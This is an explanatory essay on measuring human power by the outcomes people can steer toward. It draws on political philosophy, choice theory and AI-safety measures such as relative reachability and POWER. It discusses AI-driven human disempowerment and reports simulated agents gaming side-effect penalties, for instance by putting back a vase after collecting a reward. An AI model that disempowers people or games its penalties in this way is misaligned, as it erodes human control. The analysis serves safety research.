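# Measuring human power by the outcomes people can steer toward

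## What does it mean to measure power by outcomes?

Broadly, power is the capacity to affect what happens. Researchers have often measured it by who wins open disputes, or by who holds money and office. Measuring it by outcomes instead means listing ways the world could turn out, then working out which of them a person or group could bring about if they tried, and how reliably. Economists who study choice, political scientists who study voting and computer scientists who study artificial agents have all built measures of this kind. Some researchers now want such measures because AI systems may take over much of the work and decision-making through which people have influenced their societies.

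An elected council governs a hypothetical town. The town's charter, which no outside authority can override, lets residents vote once a year on whether to change that. They can keep the council or replace it with an open town meeting, which needs only their own cooperation. They can also vote to hand the administration to a firm that would use an AI system to do the job. In four years out of five, some firm makes an acceptable bid; otherwise, the council stays. Finally, they can vote to merge with the neighbouring city, which has to agree and has a 2 in 100 chance of doing so in any given year.

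Each of these four arrangements is an *outcome*, a way the world could turn out, described at a chosen level of detail. (Someone who cared about taxes would split "the council stays" into many outcomes, one for each rate.) All four are *reachable*, meaning that they can occur from the present state, whoever brings them about. An outcome is *steerable* if it becomes likely because the people in question aim at it. The council, the meeting and the firm are steerable, but the merger is not, since even a unanimous vote leaves it at 2 per cent. An outcome is *forceable* if a person or group can secure it whatever everyone else does, AI systems included. Only the council and the meeting are forceable. The residents' *option set*, the outcomes among which they can choose, contains two outcomes if we require certainty and three if we accept a four-in-five chance. These classifications apply to the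 residents acting together. A single resident can force none of the outcomes, and how the power of members relates to the power of their group is a separate problem.

A second town has the same four possible outcomes. Years ago it handed its administration to a firm, dismissed its clerks and let its charter lapse. The annual vote is now only advisory. However residents vote, the firm's AI system stays in charge with probability 0.97. In the remaining cases, the firm fails and the regional government installs one of the other three arrangements, each with equal probability. All four outcomes are still reachable, as in the first town, but residents can't steer toward any of them.

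### Power to and power over

The first town's residents have power *to* bring something about. Much of the classic literature is instead about power *over* other people. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defines power as a relation between people, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise have done. A policeman who turns traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, even if they all do so, because they would have done so anyway.

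Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if A does nothing. A's power, with respect to that response and that means of getting it, is M = p₁ − p₂. In his example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor's threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. When M is zero, the response is statistically independent of what A does, so A has no power over it by that means. M is negative when A's action makes the response less likely, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably leads the son to go swimming instead.

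The same subtraction works with an outcome in place of another person's response. When we compare a vote for the firm with no vote for change, the residents of the first town score 0.8 on the outcome "the firm takes over" and 0.02 on the merger. In the second town, every score is zero.

Adding up such scores is harder. Dahl asked whether he had more power than the New Haven police. He could bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought the question had no answer unless one was ready to treat the two cases as comparable, because he knew of no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people responding and the change in probability into one scale. Giving a single figure for a person's or a society's power means proposing such a scale, which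 requires some judgement about which outcomes count and for how much.

Max Weber's older definition of power comes closer to forceability. The website Who Rules America quotes him as understanding power as people's chance of realising their own will even against the resistance of others. However, a "chance" leaves room for failure, which forceability rules out by definition.

Power over people and power to achieve things do not always go together. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and get better at the game, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. Conversely, the residents of the second town may take no orders from the firm, yet they cannot change who governs them. Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate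 power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. A measure of what individuals can attain in their own lives bears mostly on incapacitation, and it might hold steady while disenfranchisement continued.

"Power to" is also more practical for questions about change over time. In *On power and empowerment*, the social psychologist Felicia Pratto (2015) asks how her own power compares with Montezuma's. The two never had any relationship, so a definition that locates power inside relationships is of little help in comparing them. Pratto defines power as the possibility of meeting one's goals, which depends on both a person's capacities and what their surroundings allow. Her definition makes it possible to compare people who never met, or a society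 with itself fifty years earlier. She then ties the scale to survival and well-being, whereas most of the formal measures count what people could attain, whether or not it is good for them.

### Ability, exercise and resources

Power is a capacity. The political theorist Keith Dowding, in an interview with New Philosopher, called it something one can have without using. If the first town has kept its council for thirty years without a contested vote, its residents have lost no power. But the second town's records might look much the same, with thirty quiet years under one administration. Records of past decisions show how people used power, but they often don't show what people could have done.

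In his book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher Peter Morriss argued that it is a mistake to reduce power to the resources it rests on, such as money, offices, votes or weapons. He called this mistake the vehicle fallacy. In the standard example, alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, but the power itself is what whisky can do to people who drink it. Resources are a natural thing to count when measuring power, but Dahl, who called them the base of power, described them as inert until someone exploits them. A president's base includes patronage, the veto and personal charm.

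Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that there is no fallacy so long as resources are measured relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on its distribution. A town with a million in its treasury can outbid rivals who have half a million, but not rivals who have two million. The reply is fair, but measuring resources this way requires knowing what everybody else holds and how they are likely to use it (Dowding accepts that strategic considerations then enter the concept of power itself). That is roughly the information needed to work out the attainable outcomes directly. A simple count of resources remains a proxy, useful when the rest of the situation stays the same.

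Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what a person can do given suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do in the conditions that actually hold. The residents of the second town have the ability to run a town meeting, since they know how to debate and count hands, but they lack the ableness because nobody would have to act on the result. Outcome measures track ableness, so a change in someone's surroundings can lower their score even if their skills stay the same.

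It is hard to decide how much of a person's surroundings to hold fixed when measuring her power. Suppose a committee of five has split two against two, and the fifth member's vote will settle the result. According to Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, the political philosopher Brian Barry held that such a voter has ableness but no ability. Dowding argued that she has neither, and that Morriss's distinction between the two fails in this case if taken as a logical one, though by 2008 he was calling the distinction important. She can change the result today, but only because the other four members are evenly split, and she can take little credit for that.

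### Power and luck

Barry's essay on the problem, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", has become the usual starting point. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his terms. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try. Their sum is your overall chance of success. The values for the two towns are as follows, in the order luck, decisiveness, sum.

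| What the residents want | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| The council | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 |
| The town meeting | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 |
| The firm and its AI system | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.97 + 0 = 0.97 |
| The merger | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 | 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 |

If the residents of both towns want the firm, those of the second are more likely to be satisfied, but purely by luck, so a satisfaction survey would rank the towns in the wrong order. In the top row, first-town residents who like their council have a decisiveness of zero because the council stays whether or not they act, yet they are the same people with the same charter. Decisiveness with respect to one wish is therefore too narrow a test of power, and the test has to cover different wishes.

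On Barry's account, an actor has more power if she remains decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. If Mexico's interests usually coincide with those of the United States and Costa Rica's do not, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful. Dowding took up this idea and defined power by holding everything about the world fixed except what other people want. The pivotal committee member then scores low, because few of the ways her colleagues might vote leave the decision to her. Many measures in this field are instead based on how well the actor would do across a range of wishes she might have herself. A forceable outcome fully passes Barry's test because no amount of opposition can prevent it.

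Dowding went on to argue that luck can be systematic. In his main example, capitalists tend to get what they want from governments without acting, because of their position in the economy and in electoral politics. Lukes and Haglund object that this makes a political arrangement look like fate. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their business, since elections depend on how the economy does, and that the Scandinavian record on incomes and welfare suggests that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. Barry (2002), in *Capitalists rule ok?*, added that the reasons for denying that capitalists have power over governments would also show that voters have no power over governments and consumers have no power over producers.

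An outcome measure settles part of this dispute because it depends on what would happen if the owners wanted something else or met resistance. Dowding himself proposed much the same test. If the owners can respond when someone challenges their interests, they are powerful as well as lucky. Lukes and Haglund also object that powerful people shape what others believe their interests to be, which is harder to answer. If a campaign talks the first town out of ever wanting a town meeting, the meeting remains in the town's option set, so a measure that only lists attainable outcomes records no loss.

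Ordinary people may also be systematically lucky, and they may be losing that luck. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, which gives whoever runs them a reason to look after people even when nobody insists on it. If AI systems become the more competitive workers and decision-makers, that second reason weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, so losses in one domain speed up losses in others. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone becoming poor. In the milder version, people keep their purchasing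 power while their part in economic decisions shrinks, and growth hides the change. This is a forecast from incentives, and nobody has observed what happens when the dependence on people ends. The paper itself remarks that this dependence is hard to notice because it has never been absent. In Barry's terms, people would lose a good deal of luck, along with the power to strike or refuse that helped secure it. Income statistics could miss both losses, so a direct measure would be useful.

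### States, policies and bits

In the formal measures, a *state* describes how things stand at a given moment, in as much detail as the problem requires. For the first town, the state only needs to include who governs this year. An *action* is something the people can do in that state, which here means casting one of four votes. Each action gives every outcome a probability. For instance, voting for the firm gives the firm a probability of 0.8, the council 0.2 and the other two outcomes 0.

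A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state that may arise. "Vote for the firm every year until a bid succeeds, then vote to keep it" is a policy. If the years are independent, the probability that it has succeeded is 0.8 after one year, 0.96 after two and 0.992 after three. For the corresponding merger policy, the probability is only 0.18 after ten years, but it passes 0.5 in the thirty-fifth. So whether the merger is steerable depends on how long the residents are prepared to wait and what probability counts as likely, and a claim about steerability means little until both are fixed.

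Most of the measures express the size of a choice in *bits*, using logarithms to base 2. The logarithm log₂ k is the number of times you have to double 1 to reach k, and a sure choice among k outcomes counts as log₂ k bits. Four outcomes make 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of them. In the first town, the reachable outcomes therefore amount to 2 bits, of which the residents can force a choice of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Counting the firm as a full third option gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is too high because the bid fails one year in five. The measures differ in how much they deduct for such unreliability. In the second town, the residents have log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because the vote makes no difference and they in effect face a single option.

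The measure uses a logarithm because the numbers of options in separate choices multiply, and the logarithm lets their bits add. If the first town could also set any of eight tax rates under either of its two forceable arrangements, it would have sixteen combinations, or 4 bits, with 1 from the form of government and 3 from the tax rate. Losing half of one's options therefore always removes exactly one bit, whether there were four options or four thousand, though people who had only four might well feel the loss more.

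## How should available options be counted?

If log₂ k is the size of a choice among k outcomes, then only the number of outcomes matters, not what they are. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three modest-looking assumptions imply that sets of options must be ranked by how many options they contain. Their subject is freedom of choice, but the literature they started usually assumes that a person gets any option in her set by choosing it, so such a set corresponds to a list of forceable outcomes.

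### The theorem

Write A ≿ B if option set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers strictly more, and A ~ B if the two tie. The ranking has to be transitive, so if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C. The axioms, as Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, sets them out, are:

- No choice: {x} ~ {y} for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever that option is.
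- Expansion: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options are better than one.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, where z is any option found in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets leaves their order unchanged.

The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all three conditions if and only if it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

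Any two sets of equal size tie, because one can be turned into the other by swapping members one at a time, and each swap produces a set that ties with the last. If x is in a set and y is not, the no-choice axiom gives {x} ~ {y}. Independence preserves this tie as the set's other members are added to both sides one at a time, so the original set ties with the one that has y in place of x. Repeated swaps give a chain such as {a, b} ~ {c, b} ~ {c, d}, and by transitivity the first and last sets tie.

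For sets of different sizes, we can again add further options to both sides, this time starting from {x, y} ≻ {x}. This shows that an extra option improves any set. If A is larger than B, we can remove options from A until the two are the same size. The resulting subset of A ties with B, and A beats that subset, so A beats B.

This only ranks the sets. Scoring a set of k options by k, k² or log₂ k would give the same order, and the case for the logarithm rests on a separate wish for the scores of independent choices to add.

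Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought counting was naive. Suppose one traveller can go to work on a red bus or a blue bus, which are identical except for the paint, and another can take the red bus or a train. Counting says they have equal choice, because each has two options. This follows from the axioms, since {blue bus} ~ {train} by the no-choice axiom, and adding the red bus to both sets preserves the tie by independence. Anyone who accepts the no-choice axiom but thinks the second traveller has more choice must therefore reject independence. On that view, how much an option adds depends on what is already available, so the blue bus adds more for someone who has only the train than for someone who has only the red bus.

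*Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett 2007) gives an example with two bus routes to a park. If someone bans you from one of them, you are still at liberty to go to the park, but you have fewer ways of getting there. Measuring by outcomes likewise treats reaching the park as one outcome, however many buses go there. The second bus may still be useful as a backup. If each bus fails to run one day in ten, independently of the other, having both raises the chance of reaching the park from 0.9 to 0.99. A score built on probabilities can express this added reliability, but a count of options can't.

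### Options worth having

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objected instead to the no-choice axiom. He imagined two trips home from the office, one on which he may only hop on one leg and one on which he may only walk. Each trip offers one option, but Sen thought it absurd to say that he had as much effective freedom when he could only hop as when he could only walk. His example also counts against expansion, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

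Taken to its limit, this objection leads to ranking sets by their best option alone. David Kreps showed in 1979 that a complete and transitive ranking has this form exactly when A ≿ B always implies A ~ A ∪ B, so adding an inferior set to a better one never helps. Such a ranking is a poor measure of power because it gives high scores for what Barry called luck. Residents of the second town who want the firm would score almost as high as anyone could.

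Some rules combine the number of options with their quality, and Ryan lists some that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1994. One could compare the best options first and use the number of options to break ties, or do the reverse. Neither order seems right. If number comes first, someone who may hop or crawl home has more freedom than someone who may only walk. If quality comes first, the smallest improvement in the best option outweighs the loss of all the others.

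In Sen's *capability approach*, the options are combinations of "functionings", meaning things a person can be or do, such as being well fed, reading, or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the set of combinations she could achieve. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The approach also accounts for differences in what people can do with the same goods. For example, a bicycle is no use to someone who can't ride. In Morriss's terms, the approach tracks ableness. (Some researchers on artificial agents use "capability" more narrowly, for the probability that a person would attain a given goal if she pursued it.) Sen's approach still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which functionings matter.

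Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that options need not be judged by the person's own preferences. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in her position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Adding the blue bus to the red one therefore leaves freedom unchanged, while adding the train increases it, since a reasonable person might well prefer the train.

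These two principles contradict the no-choice axiom if there is even one pair of options where all reasonable people agree which is better. Walking home is significant when added to hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} ~ {walk}. Hopping is insignificant when added to walking, so {walk} ~ {walk, hop}. Together these make {walk, hop} strictly better than itself. For a measure of power, I would stop applying the no-choice axiom to every case, since it is hard to see why being confined to one's worst option should always count the same as being confined to one's best.

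But Barry's distinction between luck and power supports the opposite conclusion, and it is the better guide here. Someone with only one option controls nothing, even if she likes that option. A man who may only walk is luckier than a man who may only hop, but he has no more control over how he gets home. On this view, we should keep the no-choice axiom and reject the principle that insignificant options add nothing, because permission to hop gives the walker a little control.

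Kreps had another reason for valuing options that people don't currently want, which is that they may want them later. Suppose the traveller has to commit to a set of options tonight and doesn't know whether she will be at leisure or in a hurry tomorrow, each with probability ½. At leisure, she values either bus at 6 and the train at 5. In a hurry, she values a bus at 1 and the train at 5. A set is worth the average, over her possible moods, of the best option it contains:

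- The red bus alone: (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5
- The red and blue buses: (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5
- The train alone: (5 + 5)/2 = 5
- The red bus and the train: (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5

The blue bus adds nothing to the red one and the train adds 2, as most people would expect. The train alone also beats the two buses together, so one option can be worth more than two. But if she is in a hurry only one day in a hundred, the train adds just 0.04 to the red bus. A measure of power that weighted wishes by their probability would therefore almost ignore options that people seldom want, including the option of removing a government they usually like.

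### Diversity

Another repair accounts for similarity directly, without using preferences. Ryan describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. One first decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another. The score is the number of groups. The two buses form one group, and a bus and a train form two.

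Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, let options differ by degrees. Partly with biodiversity in mind, they value a set of species by adding up the values of all the attributes found in it, counting each attribute once however many species share it. For the travellers, suppose that running on roads is worth 3, running on rails 3, and being red or being blue 0.1 each. The red and blue buses together score 3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.2, while the red bus and a grey train score 3 + 3 + 0.1 = 6.1. If each option had exactly one attribute, shared with no other option, and all attributes were worth the same, the score would be proportional to the number of options.

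The method adds up differences consistently, but someone must first choose the attributes and their values, and that choice is difficult. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not on how many times more. In *Preference diversity*, Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply the approach to groups of decision makers, representing each person by their preferences. They offer several models, which differ in which properties of a preference contribute to diversity.

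### Measuring without valuing

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that most of these repairs answer a different question. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Costella, 2021), he argues that being free to practise a religion is valuable because of what religion means to people, but that freedom also has "non-specific" value, apart from the worth of any particular thing one is free to do. If that is right, it makes sense to ask how much freedom someone has. Weighting each option by its worth does not measure this, since it only adds up the worth of the options. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded that talk of overall freedom is redundant, whereas Carter concludes that the measure should leave out the worth of the options.

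Matthew Kramer proposed measuring the physical extent of the actions open to a person and then applying multipliers for the value of those actions. Carter replies that the multipliers still depend on the worth of being free to do specific things. Sugden made a more damaging objection in *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003). He agreed that opportunity has something like non-specific value, but argued that nobody can measure it, because every way of measuring action depends on some evaluative point of view. Carter grants that the choice of a metric may well depend on such a point of view, but denies that this matters so long as the metric itself doesn't evaluate the options.

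Carter's position has a practical advantage for measuring power. If a council abolishes the right to call a town meeting after residents have stopped wanting one, a value-free count falls, whereas a measure that gives unwanted options no weight stays the same. However, Carter's defence depends heavily on the choice of units, which is the most serious problem for counting options.

### How finely should outcomes be described?

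The theorem starts from a given set of distinct options, but the world doesn't come divided up that way. Isaiah Berlin wrote, in a passage that Garnett quotes, that "possibilities of action are not discrete entities like apples". Onora O'Neill concluded that any liberty, such as the liberty to seek public office, can be divided into as many smaller liberties as one likes. Any set of liberties can therefore be made to look as numerous as any other by listing its contents more specifically.

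The first town's residents can force two outcomes, the council and the town meeting, so they have 1 bit of power. Suppose the meeting could run under any of ten rulebooks, and the residents would choose which. If we count each rulebook as a separate outcome, they have eleven options, or 3.46 bits, even though nothing in the town has changed. We can count options only after fixing a *partition*, which divides all the possible outcomes into classes so that each outcome falls into exactly one.

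The choice of partition can also reverse a ranking. Alder and Birch are two more imaginary towns. Alder's residents can choose a council or a town meeting, and the meeting can use any one of the same ten rulebooks, but the region fixes their tax rate at 5 per cent. Birch has to keep its council, but its residents can set any whole-number tax rate from 3 to 10 per cent.

| What the description includes | Alder | Birch |
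|---|---|---|
| Form of government | 2 options, 1 bit | 1 option, 0 bits |
| Form of government and tax rate | 2 options, 1 bit | 8 options, 3 bits |
| Form of government, tax rate and rulebook | 11 options, 3.46 bits | 8 options, 3 bits |

Alder leads under the first description, Birch under the second, and Alder again under the third. All three descriptions are reasonable, and each refines the one before. Preferring the finer description doesn't settle the ranking, because someone who favored Birch could refine further by distinguishing the ways its council might spend the money.

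If one option set contains everything in another, it never counts as smaller, whichever partition we use for both. If each set has something the other lacks, either can come out ahead if we describe its extra options in enough detail, provided the people concerned can choose among those details. A pure loss of options is therefore much easier to establish than an exchange of some options for others. Comparisons over long periods are harder still because the list of possible outcomes itself changes.

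A careless partition of outcomes can even credit people with power they don't have. In the second town, votes have no effect on who governs. The residents can still determine whether "the firm stays after a vote for the council" or "the firm stays after a vote for the merger" comes true. But these outcomes differ only in how the residents voted, so counting them separately would overstate the residents' power.

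Carter handles the problem of detail by treating space and time as if they came in small, equal units and counting the movements a person can make among them. Garnett objects that Carter's only reason for stopping at any particular size is that the sum would otherwise be impossible. Carter says that smaller units are more accurate, but it is unclear what they would measure more accurately, since a count with infinitely small units has no finite value to approximate.

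Garnett proposes that people's control should set how finely options are described. On his account, roughly, you are at liberty to do something if you would succeed when you tried. Nobody can move an arm so that every subatomic particle follows a specified path, so movements described that finely are not among anyone's options. He would count the most specific things a person can do on purpose, and there are finitely many of those.

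This is close to the idea of a steerable outcome, and it makes a person's options depend partly on what she knows. Garnett describes a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock with a seven-digit code. She can enter any sequence, including the right one, so a list of her physically possible movements would include her escape. But she doesn't know the code, so she is not at liberty to open the door. A single guess has a one in ten million chance of being right.

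The proposal shows that a count can be finite and well defined, but not that it is a sensible measure of how much power someone has, a question Garnett deliberately leaves aside. By this method, a resident who can set her heating to any of a thousand levels has almost 10 bits of choice, while a town voting between two governments has 1 bit.

### Weights, distances and lists

Weights can keep the total from growing when somebody splits an outcome. If the town meeting has a weight of 1 and we divide it into ten versions, we can give each a weight of 0.1 so the total stays the same. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy argued for adding up weights in this way. If extra options always increase freedom, and merely reallocating options among people can never increase everyone's freedom, then options can be weighted so that one set offers more freedom than another exactly when its total weight is greater.

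Somebody still has to choose the weights. Alder and Birch can both have a council with a 5 per cent tax rate, so the comparison depends on their other options. If each of Birch's seven other tax rates has a weight of 1, Alder scores higher only if the town meeting has a weight above 7. This is better than arguing about partitions, because people can discuss how much self-government matters compared with setting the tax rate. But Carter hoped to measure power without valuing the options, and weights based on the options' importance rule that out.

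Measuring distances between options deals with near-duplicates. If the ten rulebooks are all similar, they fall into one group and Alder keeps its score of 2. Birch's score under the grouping rule depends on how close two tax rates must be to count as similar, so the choice of threshold now affects which town leads, as the choice of partition did before. If the threshold is one percentage point, the eight rates form four groups and Birch leads. If it is three points, they form two groups and the towns tie. If it is seven points, they form one group and Alder leads.

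Even with an agreed threshold, the scale used to measure distance can matter. Suppose a cyclist can choose any speed from 10 to 20 kilometres per hour, and a motorist in a slow car any speed from 30 to 60. The motorist's range of speeds is three times as wide. Minutes per kilometre is also a scale with equal units, but on that scale the cyclist's range runs from 6 down to 3 and the motorist's from 2 down to 1, so the cyclist's is three times as wide.

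The remaining reply is to give up on a complete inventory and agree on a short list of basic capabilities, such as being able to stay healthy, get an education and take part in politics. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, while Sen declined to fix one for all purposes. A list avoids splitting options arbitrarily, and it prevents many trivial options, such as the settings on a heating dial, from outweighing important ones, such as voting in an election. But to say whether people have enough of an item on the list, one still needs some idea of how much of it they have. Garnett makes this point about John Rawls, who replaced the goal of the most extensive total liberty with a list of specific liberties. A group that may assemble for five minutes a year on a mountain top is free to assemble, yet it lacks freedom of assembly in the ordinary sense.

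The result can also depend on what goes on the list. A list of personal necessities would miss what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, discuss who should decide on the goals. Experts may be paternalistic if they decide for other people, but people who decide for themselves may leave out things they have stopped imagining, like the women in a South Indian fishing village who often saw domestic violence as a force of nature. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), Sugden argues that measures based on the contents of an opportunity set miss open-ended opportunities, which liberals should value. For example, a list of four forms of government leaves out a town's ability to invent a fifth.

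Gram and colleagues recommend that researchers state their assumptions, settle on one main measure, and use the alternatives to test how far the results depend on the researchers' own values. An analyst could do the same for option sets by choosing a partition and weights before seeing the results, then repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices. For Alder and Birch, the order would keep changing, so the analyst would have to report that neither town has more choice overall. If Alder lost its right to call a meeting and gained nothing, no reasonable partition and weights would show an increase.

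## How is influence over the future turned into a number?

An option set lists what people can get just by choosing it. But much of what people want takes several steps and may go wrong, and counting options doesn't show whether an outcome is one year away or thirty. Researchers who build artificial agents have devised measures that account for chance and delay, usually to give an agent a goal or to stop it from doing damage. The "agent" in their formulas can also be a person or a town.

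Most of this work uses a *Markov decision process*, a model with states, actions and probabilities in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, represents impatience by counting an event k steps from now γᵏ times as much as the same event today. With γ = 0.9 and yearly steps, an event two years away counts 0.81 times as much as one today.

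### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop AI agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so they penalise an agent for making future states harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

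R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all the agent's policies. If the agent never arrives, that case contributes zero.

In the first town, the residents are the agent and γ = 0.9. They already have their council, so its reachability is 1. The town meeting is one vote away, so its reachability is 0.9. A failed bid for the firm leaves the residents where they started, so the firm's reachability R satisfies R = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2R), which gives about 0.88. The merger's reachability is 0.15. Without discounting, it would be 1, like the others, because residents who kept asking would eventually get the merger.

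*Relative reachability* compares the present state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum is over all states x, and |S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability, ignoring gains. If the town meeting became impossible and nothing else changed, the loss would be 0.9/4 = 0.225. If the merger became impossible instead, the loss would be only 0.04. If the neighbouring city became keen to merge just as the meeting became impossible, the loss would still be 0.225.

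A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a small simulated world called Box, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or down into a corner where it will stay for good. The agent can't exactly undo either move, so the simpler penalty is the same for both. Relative reachability gives the move into the corner a higher penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

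The choice of baseline matters too. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, can give an agent a reason to interfere with other people. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent that compares outcomes with the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result of each action with what would have followed from doing nothing at that one step. In their simulations, relative reachability with this baseline avoided these faults, though they don't claim there are no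 others.

Measuring a decline in human power also requires a baseline. Comparing the present with a fixed starting date counts every option lost since then, including those that people gave up willingly. If each step is instead compared with the one before it, a loss counts only once, when it happens. A town that lost its vote long ago then shows no further loss, and a long decline appears only if someone adds up the steps.

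A more serious limitation for measuring human power is that the measure averages over what one agent could reach, and in its original use that agent is the machine. Suppose the AI system that runs the second town could resign at any time in favour of a town meeting. With the AI system as the agent, the meeting's reachability is 0.9, the same as for the first town's residents, even though the AI system decides whether the second town's meeting takes over. An assistant that locked people out of their own institutions would incur little penalty so long as it could let them back in. Measuring human power with this formula requires treating people as the agent and the machine as part of their environment.

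### POWER

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, allow any goal that a *reward function* can express, meaning a rule R that gives each state a number for how good it is. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect when it starts from s. They define power, which they write in capitals, by averaging over a distribution of reward functions:

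POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The two adjustments make this a measure of control over the future. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer change. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

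Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets that state's reward, which averages ½. An agent that can stay put or move to one other state and remain there gets the better of two draws, which averages ⅔. With k such states the average is k/(k + 1), so four states give ⅘. Delays in reaching a state, or limits on staying there, lower the average. If an agent can visit the second state but must return after each visit, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and its POWER falls from ⅔ to about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

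For the residents of the second town, POWER is ½, because their vote has no effect and they get an average draw whatever they want. In the first town, POWER approaches ⅘ as γ approaches 1, because very patient residents can get whichever of the four arrangements they like best, even the merger. The ½ that people get without controlling anything is what Barry called luck. Under this distribution, anyone who acted the same way whatever she wanted would average ½, so POWER minus ½ is the average gain from trying, which is decisiveness averaged over many possible wishes.

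The paper also shows that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then POWER in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.95. A town would therefore lose very little POWER by handing its administration to an AI system at one vote if it could be sure of taking it back at the next. If it couldn't take the administration back, this limit wouldn't apply. The result assumes that the state includes everything relevant, so if the clerks forget how to do their jobs in the meantime, taking the administration back doesn't return the town to the state it left.

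POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in a state with no way out, an agent trapped there has the most POWER possible. They respond with a theorem that if the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, with different states in the corresponding positions, then the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. "Most" here refers to the different ways of reassigning the same rewards to the states. The theorem can rank some states that have no options in common, which checking whether one option set contains the other can't do. But it doesn't measure how much more power one state offers, and for many pairs of states neither test gives a ranking.

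When each state's reward is drawn independently, POWER again depends on how finely outcomes are described. If Alder's council and its town meeting are one state each, very patient residents have a POWER of ⅔. If each of the meeting's ten rulebooks is a separate state with its own independent reward, their POWER is 11/12. It returns to ⅔ if the distribution always gives all ten rulebooks the same reward. So POWER can avoid being inflated by near-duplicates, but only if whoever chooses the distribution decides which outcomes people would regard as much the same.

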